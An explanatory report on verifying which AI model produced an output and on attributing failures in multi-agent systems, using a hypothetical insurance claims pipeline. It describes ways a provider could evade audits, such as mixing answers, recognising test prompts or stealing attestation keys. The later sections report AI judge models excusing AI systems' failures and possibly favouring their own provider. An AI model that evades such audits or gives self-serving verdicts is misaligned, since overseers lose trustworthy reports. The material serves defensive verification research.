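Several recent proposals try to link AI agents to the people responsible for them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose giving agents signed credentials based on existing standards for logging in to internet services. The credentials would identify the user and the agent, and state what the user has allowed the agent to do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, also calls for ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. In February 2026, NIST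 invited comments on a plan to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents.

These proposals mostly concern who is acting now, but an auditor may also want to know who made an earlier decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as the release of a new version, to the approvals and waivers behind them. At the insurer, such a record could show who accepted the Reader's update and whether anyone had agreed to skip the tests.

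A signed credential still proves only that someone with the right key signed a statement. If the Decider's provider signs a statement that it ran its best model, the insurer can hold the provider to that claim, but the provider may have run a cheaper model to save money.

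## Can it be proved which model produced an output?

The Decider's trace entry lists "General model, June version" as the model that answered. The provider supplies that name, and even a tamper-evident log cannot show that it is correct.

A provider can save money by running a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may also divert requests to another model when the requested one is busy, without intending to deceive.

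### How often do endpoints serve something else?

An endpoint is the internet address to which a customer sends requests for a particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for endpoints that serve open models, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, and collects several answers to each. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

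$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)],$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the reference copy, $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 30 places on average, but answers from different sources match in only 24. The statistic is then 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. To find out whether 12 is unusually large, the auditor calculates the statistic many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference copy.

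In trials on models deliberately quantised or otherwise altered, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent with about ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models published by Meta. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights run at both full and 16-bit precision. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a software mistake or something else. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

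The results are worse for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 to customers who face high prices or regional restrictions. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. They used a fingerprinting program to compare each endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the program identified a different model from the one advertised. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini, for example, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

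On endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, the program wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain all 11 failures. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, which costs more, and a reseller is unlikely to make that swap to save money. The insurer's cloud provider is also a very different business from an anonymous reseller, so these results are weak evidence of how likely the provider is to cheat.

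Testing whether a provider is serving the model it claims has become cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. For each audit, the researchers put five such questions to the model 50 times each and compare the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 current models as another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

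A provider that expects an audit can make the result much less reliable. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a model and its 8-bit copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, a version of the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture only about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Conversely, Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make an endpoint fail even though it was running the right model.

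These tests also evaluate an endpoint from many answers, usually after the event. To find out which model handled claim 4817, an auditor needs evidence tied to that output.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The strongest evidence of this kind is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, applies the idea to language models. As *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) summarises it, the model's owner first commits to the weights and then proves that the calculation used them. For the Decider, this would work as follows:

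1. The provider publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later substitute different ones without the code ceasing to match.
2. For each request, the provider runs the model and constructs a proof that this output follows from this input and the committed weights.
3. The insurer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It needs neither the weights nor a second run of the model.

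*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines three properties that a proof system should have. Completeness means an honest provider can convince an honest customer. Soundness means a dishonest provider cannot prove a false statement. Zero knowledge means the customer learns only that the statement is true, so the provider can keep its weights secret.

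The proof does not show that the committed weights are those of "General model, June version". A provider could commit to a cheaper model on the first day and then prove that it used that model every time. Someone the insurer trusts would have to examine the committed model and confirm which model it is.

Speed is the main obstacle. Most proof systems require the developer to express the whole model as basic arithmetic, which is difficult for some steps in a language model, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. In 2022, according to Gao and colleagues, one system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, an image classifier small enough for a phone. Two years later, *zkLLM* took roughly 15 minutes for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). Running the model without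 a proof takes less than a tenth of a second per token. A more general system from 2025 took about 44 minutes per token for the 7-billion-weight version.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that *zkLLM* would take about 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens and another 18 days to validate it, based on multiplying two measured times, 986 and 803 seconds, by 2,000. That is probably far too pessimistic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the 986 seconds as the time needed to make the commitment, which depends only on the weights and so has to be made only once, and the 803 seconds as the time needed to prove one pass through the model. One pass can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, so a single proof should be able to cover the whole answer.

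Fifteen minutes per payment is still too slow for routine use, but the insurer could ask for a proof only when someone disputes a payment. The provider would still have to run the proof-friendly version of the model from the start, because the ordinary version might give a slightly different answer. *NanoZK* (2026) instead divides the proof by layer, or stage of the model's calculation. Its method also avoids a "trusted setup", a preparatory step that could let someone forge proofs if they kept the secret numbers used in it. However, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the method.

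### Why honest reruns differ

A trusted verifier would need much less computation to run the same model on the same input and compare the answers. But an honest provider could fail this test, because computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

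The order of additions can change for innocent reasons. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can make the software group its additions differently. Using a different type of GPU, the chip that runs most AI models, or spreading the model over several GPUs can have the same effect. Some models also use only part of their network for each token, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which part is used.

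These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score, and everything it writes afterwards may then change as well. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although the software always chose the token with the highest score. Cai and colleagues ran their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, compared the answers with those from several providers, and never got an exact match.

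The study that reported the 80 answers also showed how to remove much of the variation. Its software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so reruns on the same hardware match exactly. If the provider and the verifier use different hardware or software, the verifier must decide how large a difference to tolerate.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

One solution is to compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to its answer. TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, does this in four steps:

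1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations from the model's last hidden layer and keeps the 128 largest, together with their positions. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. The provider encodes these numbers as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, and sends it with the answer. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.
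3. A verifier with a copy of the model feeds in the prompt and the finished answer. Since the answer already exists, the model can process all its tokens at once, which is much faster than writing them one by one.
4. The verifier compares its own largest activations with the provider's. Computers store each one as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

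Honest reruns on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125. A limit of 38 separated all the honest cases from these altered ones. But the researchers chose their limits after looking at the errors in their own experiments, so the separation may not be perfect in new conditions. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model was also small.

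*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model with help from computers outside the project's control. Verifiers could check work up to 100 times faster than the other computers produced it, and they could save more time by checking a random sample. Since nobody knew which answers would be checked, cheating on any of them risked a penalty. If a provider cheats on 1 per cent of requests, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. For disputes about single payments, the insurer could store every fingerprint and check only the ones it needs.

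Karvonen and colleagues propose a more sensitive fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider and the verifier use the same random numbers to compress thousands of activations into a few values, perhaps eight, and then measure the distance between the two results. In tests on three open models, two tokens of output were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The method also needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints.

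Both kinds of fingerprint show that a text and a set of activations belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could produce "Payment: €1,600" by any means, run the real model over those words and send a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves little reason to cheat, because the provider has to run the expensive model anyway. But they also report that a model can often process a finished text three to five times faster than it can generate one. A provider could therefore generate the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprint, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC would not detect this.

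### Checking the choice of words

Token-DiFR, the other method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the tokens themselves. It relies on the way most software for running language models adds randomness. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software then adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i.$$

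The seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. It runs the model over the provider's answer and calculates, at each position,

$$\delta=\max_i z_i-z_t,$$

where $t$ is the token that the provider reported. If the verifier would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose its totals are 5.31 for "approved" and 5.30 for "rejected". If the provider reported "rejected", $\delta$ is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "rejected" were 2.10, $\delta$ would be 3.21, and rounding would be a poor excuse.

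The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with that of runs it knows to be honest. More than 98 per cent of tokens normally match exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly, while a subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically needed 1,000 to 5,000. The Decider's answer may be only a few tokens long. Token-DiFR could therefore use the answers to many claims to show that the provider had used a cheaper model, but a single claim would often have too few tokens. The insurer should also choose the seed, since a provider could otherwise try different seeds until it found one that suited its answer.

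Setting the tolerance is partly a judgement. For one of the three models, a widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from the compressed working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison and say that users have to decide which differences they will accept. A wide tolerance avoids flagging honest providers with unusual hardware, but it also misses cheating that has an equally small effect.

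Token-DiFR and the fingerprints all require the verifier to have the model's weights. Anyone can get these for an open model, but if the Decider's weights are secret, the provider would have to give them to an independent auditor.

### Attestation by hardware

The provider can keep its weights secret if the insurer is willing to trust the chip that runs the model. Some processors and GPUs can run software in a protected environment, where the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change it. Attestation then tells the customer which software is inside, through a chain of signatures:

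1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the provider starts the protected environment, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. That software checks the hash of the model's weights and creates a new pair of keys for signing answers.
4. The insurer sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the software's hash and the new public key. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
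5. The insurer checks the certificate and the chip's signature, and compares the hash with that of software it has approved. From then on, it can accept answers signed with the new key.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected environment slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3 per cent. With a single request, it fell by about 15 per cent. They consider such an environment the most robust protection against substitution, but it requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation. Someone also has to inspect the software, because a hash cannot show whether a program checks the weights or passes requests to another model.

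The insurer would now depend on the manufacturer and on the security of the chip's key. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered such keys by reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with a stolen key can sign reports about software that never ran. Attacks that require access to the machine are a particular problem here, because the provider whose honesty is in question usually has that access.

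### Signed outputs and watermarks

A provider could sign its answers with an ordinary key. The signature ties the exact text to the provider but does not prove which model wrote it unless attestation shows that the key belongs to approved software. Anyone can also remove the signature and pass on the text.

A watermark is a pattern in the wording of an output. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, before choosing each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7 or so. A text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. But a five-token payment decision without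 a watermark will be all green by chance about one time in 32.

Translating or thoroughly rewording a text replaces most of the tokens and can remove the watermark. Even an intact watermark may identify only the provider, because several models can share the same one, as Cai and colleagues point out. Watermarking can also make an honest provider look dishonest. It changes how often the model uses certain words, and Gao and colleagues' test is meant to detect it along with other alterations.

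### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Who must be trusted | How a provider could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The endpoint's answers differ from those of the named model | From under 1 cent to about $1 per audit in the studies above | The source of the reference answers | Mix in real answers or recognise the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The output follows from this input and the committed weights | About 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights | Whoever confirms what the committed model is | Commit to the wrong model at the start |
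| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The text and its fingerprint fit the named model | A few bytes per token and a fast rerun | A verifier with the weights | Have something else write the text, or stay within the tolerance |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens fit the named model, settings and seed | A fast rerun | A verifier with the weights | Stay within the tolerance |
| Hardware attestation | Approved software ran in a protected environment | 3 to 15 per cent lower output in one test | The chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software | Steal a key or attack the machine |
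| Signed output | The holder of a key vouched for this exact text | Negligible | The signer | Name the wrong model |
| Watermark | A fairly long text probably came from a system with the secret rule | Little computing, but slightly altered wording | Whoever keeps the rule | Use the same watermark on a cheaper model |

For a Decider with secret weights, attestation looks like the most practical choice if the provider will agree to it. If the insurer switched to an open model, it could store fingerprints and pay a third party to check some of them. In either case, the insurer should arrange this before a dispute, because nobody can fingerprint a calculation after it has finished.

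### When the right model gives the wrong answer

If one of these methods shows that the Reader's supplier used a cheaper model, the supplier has broken its contract. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the substitution caused the overpayment, because the promised model might also have read €1,700. To find out, she would have to run that model on the same scan.

An endpoint that matches a model's fingerprint can still perform much worse than the official one. Zhang and colleagues tested endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash by three resellers, and all three matched that model's fingerprint. Yet they answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own endpoint. The researchers could not establish why.

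Suppose the Reader's supplier instead provides a valid proof with its result of €1,700. The proof shows that the agreed version of the Reader received this scan and that nobody altered the output, so the auditor can rule out a secret substitution. But the agreed version misread the claimant's 2 as a 7, and the proof is valid whether or not the reading is correct. The auditor has to look at the form to discover that the loss was €1,200.

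## How well can people and models name the faulty part by reading the log?

Even with a complete and authentic trace, someone has to read it and work out where the payment went wrong. The trace for our claim has only four entries, but systems built from several language models can produce dozens, many of them long passages of text. A mistake may also look reasonable where it occurs.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such log. A user asks how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, with Wikipedia as the source. A component called the recycling expert spends several steps looking for the price of a bottle on Wikipedia and fails to find it. The validation expert then uses an assumed price. It later notes that somebody should check Wikipedia again, but the run ends with an answer that relies on the assumption. The paper identifies the validation expert's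 use of the assumed price as the decisive step. One could also argue that the recycling expert was at fault because it never found the real price.

### How long it takes people

The bottle log comes from Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 along with their definition of a decisive error. The benchmark contains logs of 184 failures from 127 systems. Captain-Agent assembled 126 of the systems, one for each task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One and have 5 to 130 steps.

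Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. When a component failed to find something on the web, the log was not enough, and they had to visit the sites to see whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and the three discussed these cases until they all agreed. They then checked one another's work.

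The benchmark treats the agreed labels as the correct answers, so it has no separate score for people. But the doubts suggest that expert readers working alone would disagree quite often, as they did when labelling TraceElephant. It is also unclear whether such failures have one correct answer.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures for a language model:

- **Whole log at once:** The model receives the task and every step, then names a component and a step.
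- **Step by step:** The model reads the log from the beginning and decides at each step whether it contains a mistake. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Halving:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The table gives GPT-4o's average scores across short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

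| Procedure | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's main figures, 53.5 per cent for naming the component and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, therefore come from different procedures. Even the better figure for steps is barely above chance.

The two gradual procedures can fail even when the model answers most questions correctly. If a model wrongly flags one good step in twenty and the real mistake is at step 30, a step-by-step search has a 77 per cent chance of stopping too early. Repeatedly halving a 64-step log takes only six questions, but a model that answers each correctly nine times in ten will get all six right only 53 per cent of the time. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems and lets the model compare all the components,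 but models often struggle to find one detail in a long text.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model read the whole log to choose a component, then go step by step through that component's actions. This combination found the right step in 12.3 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 7.9 per cent for the step-by-step procedure alone. It used about 149,000 tokens per log, almost nine times as many as a single reading.

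Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and all three procedures almost never found the right step in logs of more than 90 steps. Near misses were more common. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it named a step within five steps of the labelled mistake in 43 per cent of the Magentic-One cases. That could save an engineer a lot of searching, but it helps less in deciding who pays, because eleven steps may include several suppliers' components.

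### Newer models

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, retested part of Who&When with current models. Three of them did best on at least one measure:

| Model | Component, short logs | Step, short logs | Component, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
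| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If those were the sizes, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 long logs and Opus 4.8 in 11, a difference too small to show that either model is better. With so few logs, Opus 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 54 per cent.

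Opus 5 named the right component in 23 of the 28 long logs, more than twice as often as it found the right step. The long logs all come from Magentic-One, which has the same five components in every run. WebSurfer, the component that browses the web, made the decisive mistake most often, so a model can blame WebSurfer for the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right component.

For the benchmark *CatchBench*, released in August, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models all 126 short logs. Each model read the whole log at once, with every step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step most often, in 45.2 per cent of runs, compared with 11.9 per cent for random choice. However, its lead over the next three models was too small to be reliable. In separate repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent.

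The two studies agree fairly well. The best current models find the labelled step in about half of short logs, a large improvement on GPT-4o, which found it in about 13 per cent when it read the whole log at once. An insurer that billed suppliers based on these verdicts would still name the wrong step about half the time.

### Drawing a graph first

A log lists steps in the order they happened, which can hide how an error spread. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, propose a method called CHIEF that first works out which steps depended on which. Here is how it might handle the €1,600 payment, if the trace includes the claim form and the policy library:

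1. **Build the graph.** A language model divides the log into subtasks and summarises what each component observed, thought, did and produced. It then links each output to the steps that used it. The Reader's €1,700 and the Retriever's clause lead to the Decider, and the Decider's €1,600 leads to the Checker.
2. **Write a checklist for each subtask.** The loss must match the form, and the clause must be in force. The payment must follow from the correct loss and deductible, and the Checker may approve only a payment that agrees with the form and the current policy.
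3. **Search backwards.** Starting with the last subtask, the model marks every step that fails its checklist. All four components fail.
4. **Separate origins from symptoms.** For each marked step, the model asks whether an earlier error explains it. The Decider's wrong inputs explain its €1,600, so the method clears the Decider. The Reader had the right form and the Retriever had access to the current clause, so their errors began with them.
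5. **Discard corrected errors.** If the Checker had replaced €1,600 with €1,000, the earlier mistakes would no longer count. It did not.

The Reader and the Retriever could still be at fault, and so could the Checker if it was supposed to catch their mistakes. CHIEF must nevertheless name one step, and its instructions favour the step that first makes recovery difficult, so its answer again depends on what the Checker was supposed to do.

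CHIEF has an extra test for runs that get stuck in a loop in systems where a planner instructs other components. In one log, the planner kept requesting a shop that was open 24 hours and had self-service printing, but WebSurfer kept ignoring the self-service requirement. The test attributes this failure to WebSurfer. In another log, WebSurfer found that version 1 of something was out of date and supplied a link to version 2, but the planner kept requesting searches about version 1. The test attributes this failure to the planner.

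Using DeepSeek-V3.2 and given the correct answers, CHIEF found the faulty step in 52.0 per cent of short logs and 29.3 per cent of long ones, compared with 13.5 and 5.2 per cent for reading the whole log at once. On long logs, the graph alone raised step accuracy to 19.0 per cent but lowered component accuracy from 50.0 to 37.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that so much structure overloads the model unless the checklists and later tests also guide it.

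CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per long log, roughly two and a half times as many as a single reading. A method that re-ran each task repeatedly did better on long logs, at 41.4 per cent, but used almost eight times as many tokens as CHIEF. CHIEF also depends on the language model that draws the graph, because a false link between two steps can make the verdict wrong.

It is unclear how much the graph would help the newest models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reached about 51 and 52 per cent on short logs without one, though on a smaller test set. Wang and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but none as recent as those two.

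### Learning from labelled failures

Small models answer these questions badly, but Zheng and colleagues found that their activations contain more information about the mistake than their answers do. They ran the logs through seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights and saved the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on logs whose faulty step they knew. The probe gives each step a score,

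$$s(x)=w^\top \hat{x}+b,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the list of activations adjusted to a common scale, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. On a new log, the step with the highest score is the probe's choice.

For the largest model, a version of Qwen, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14.3 per cent of short logs and 7.1 per cent of long ones, while the probe found it in 47.6 and 28.6 per cent. For all seven models, probes found the right step more often than every prompting method, a difference that Zheng and colleagues call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

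That name may be an overstatement. The probes learned from labelled failures, whereas the prompted models received no such training. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a much simpler program on labelled failures, which ranks steps by the words and short strings of characters they contain, without using a language model. On the 126 short logs, it put the right step first in 37.5 per cent of cases and among its top three in 77.8 per cent. The probes may therefore have partly learned what mistakes in this benchmark tend to look like.

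A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues is better evidence for the gap. Language models contain attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each part of the preceding text. The researchers used labelled logs to find up to five heads that tended to focus on the faulty step. On a new log, they picked the step by majority vote across these heads, then adjusted the model's calculation to favour that step in its answer. This method found the faulty step more often than any of the three prompting methods, for every model and both lengths of log. The labels helped to choose the heads but did not change what they focused on, so the information was probably already in the model.

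Neither technique did better than asking Opus 5 the question directly. Both also require access to the model's internals, which the insurer would not normally have if it rented the model from a provider.

Another approach is to train a model to trace failures. This requires many labelled examples, and people take 27 minutes to label each one. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues generated labels automatically by re-running failed tasks with changes and by planting known errors. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on these examples, and report that it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Feeding its diagnoses back to two existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

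The advantage may not carry over easily to other models. Wang and colleagues report that AgenTracer's step accuracy on short logs was 42.9 per cent with the correct answer and 37.3 per cent without it. Xia and colleagues applied the same method to four other models without the correct answers and got between 2.4 and 11.9 per cent. They were testing a competing method of their own, and small differences in their AgenTracer setup might matter, but the gap is very large.

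Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Duan and colleagues trained and tested their program separately on each benchmark. It found 90.9 per cent of planted errors but only 27.1 per cent of the natural ones in TraceElephant, although it had far fewer natural examples to learn from. Even with planted errors, its accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent on systems missing from its training data, slightly below the 49.4 per cent achieved by always naming the last step. An insurer should therefore test a trained tracer on its own claims pipeline before buying it.

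### Which components do the judges excuse?

Xia and colleagues found that the components most often involved in models' wrong verdicts tended to be those that check or retrieve information late in a run, where an earlier mistake first becomes visible. These components were also among those most often at fault, so a model that blames them will often be right. In the claims pipeline, the Checker would be the obvious component for a model to blame wrongly.

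This bias matters when an insurer adds up many verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that all three reading procedures correctly identified WebSurfer as the component most often at fault in the Magentic-One failures, even though they were unreliable on individual cases. An insurer could use such totals to decide which component to repair first, but it should not divide a year's losses in the same proportions, because the Checker's share could include many errors that began with the Reader.

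Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found another bias in a study of AI systems that write software. When such a system fails a test task, it may have made a mistake, or the task may have unclear instructions or a broken test. People who classified these failures agreed closely, with a score of 0.929 out of a possible 1. The researchers then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate each failure. They tried three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access to the files, and with permission to run code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests agreed most closely with the human labels, scoring 0.833.

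The weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task rather than the AI system, plausibly justifying the system's behaviour instead of finding the cause. Being able to run code helped some models more than others, so better access does not reliably make a poor judge accurate.

If the Decider's provider used its own model to investigate disputed claims, that model might attribute errors to ambiguous instructions from the insurer or a badly organised policy library, and either explanation could sound convincing. The bias that Hu and colleagues found concerns weak judges rather than judges with a commercial interest, so it does not prove that a provider's model would favour the provider's product. However, Kim and colleagues found that models tend to overrate others from the same provider, which is a separate reason for concern. The provider would also choose the investigating model and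 write its instructions.

Overall accuracy would not reveal whether a judge favors its provider. Suppose the provider is at fault in 50 of 100 failures, and its judge gives the right verdict in 80. If the judge wrongly clears the provider in 10 of the other 20 and wrongly blames it in 10, it still blames the provider 50 times, though not always for the right failures. If all 20 errors clear the provider, the judge blames it only 30 times. Before accepting any judge, the insurer should test it on failures with known causes and count how often it wrongly clears and wrongly blames each supplier.

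## What does re-running the system with one part changed show?

A model that reads the log and attributes the failure to the Reader is in effect predicting that the insurer would have paid the right amount if the Reader had given the right loss. The insurer can test this by re-running the claim with the Reader's figure corrected, a technique called counterfactual replay. Some methods described as counterfactual don't re-run anything. Liao and colleagues, for example, use a model to judge whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure.

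### Replaying one claim

A test of the Reader on claim 4817 would go like this:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the Reader answered, including the form and the policy library.
2. Replace the Reader's €1,700 with €1,200.
3. Let the Retriever, the Decider and the Checker continue on their own.
4. Note whether the insurer pays €1,000.
5. Repeat all this several times, and then the same number of times with the original €1,700 left in place.

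One way to restore the state is to load a saved copy of the system, called a checkpoint. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the state from the trace. Its software restarts the system and intercepts each call to a model or a tool. If the request matches the one in the trace, the software returns the recorded answer; otherwise the replay stops. At the chosen step, the software makes the change, and all later calls go to the real models and tools.

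The investigator also has to choose a replacement for the original output. It could be the correct output, a fresh answer from the same component, or that component's answer under edited instructions. These replacements test different things, and the studies below do not all use the same one.

### Runs that recover by themselves

One re-run is weak evidence, because components built on language models can answer differently each time. Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with the model's temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. They then repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and in 39 cases at least one repeat failed.

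Failed runs can also succeed when simply restarted. Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning with no guidance, up to three times each, and 6.9 per cent eventually passed. One task that passed asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run had failed because it could not extract the weather records. The successful re-run did not find them either, but it gave the accepted answer of 30 per cent, with a note that this relied on general historical patterns.

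So a change deserves credit only for the successes that would not have happened without it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the success rate of a control, in which the original action stays in place and the rest of the run continues afresh:

$$\text{score}=100\left(\frac{s}{k}-\frac{c}{k}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the number of continuations that succeed after the change, $c$ is the number that succeed in the control, and $k$ is the number of continuations of each kind, set at five.

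Suppose the Checker notices a wrong payment only some of the time. The insurer pays €1,000 in four of five continuations with the Reader's figure corrected, and in three of five with the original €1,700. The score is therefore 80 − 60 = 20 points, a difference of one run, which is weaker evidence against the Reader than the first result alone suggests.

Five continuations are too few to settle a dispute about one claim. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 72 per cent. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 points takes about 100 continuations, plus about 100 more for the control.

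### How often one change rescues a run

In an October 2026 preprint, Canale and Soulis used their score to compare 13 models as diagnosticians. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They collected 62 systematic failures, in which the agent failed the task at least twice in three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when the run was replayed. They gave the diagnosing model the whole run and told it that the run had failed, but not why. The model named one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued alone. The software removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that the diagnosing model could not coach the agent.

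One failure shows how much the choice of step and action matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email him, but the email was missing or incomplete.

| Replacement | Successes after the change | Successes in the control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 (seven models' choice, with slightly different wording) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
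| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

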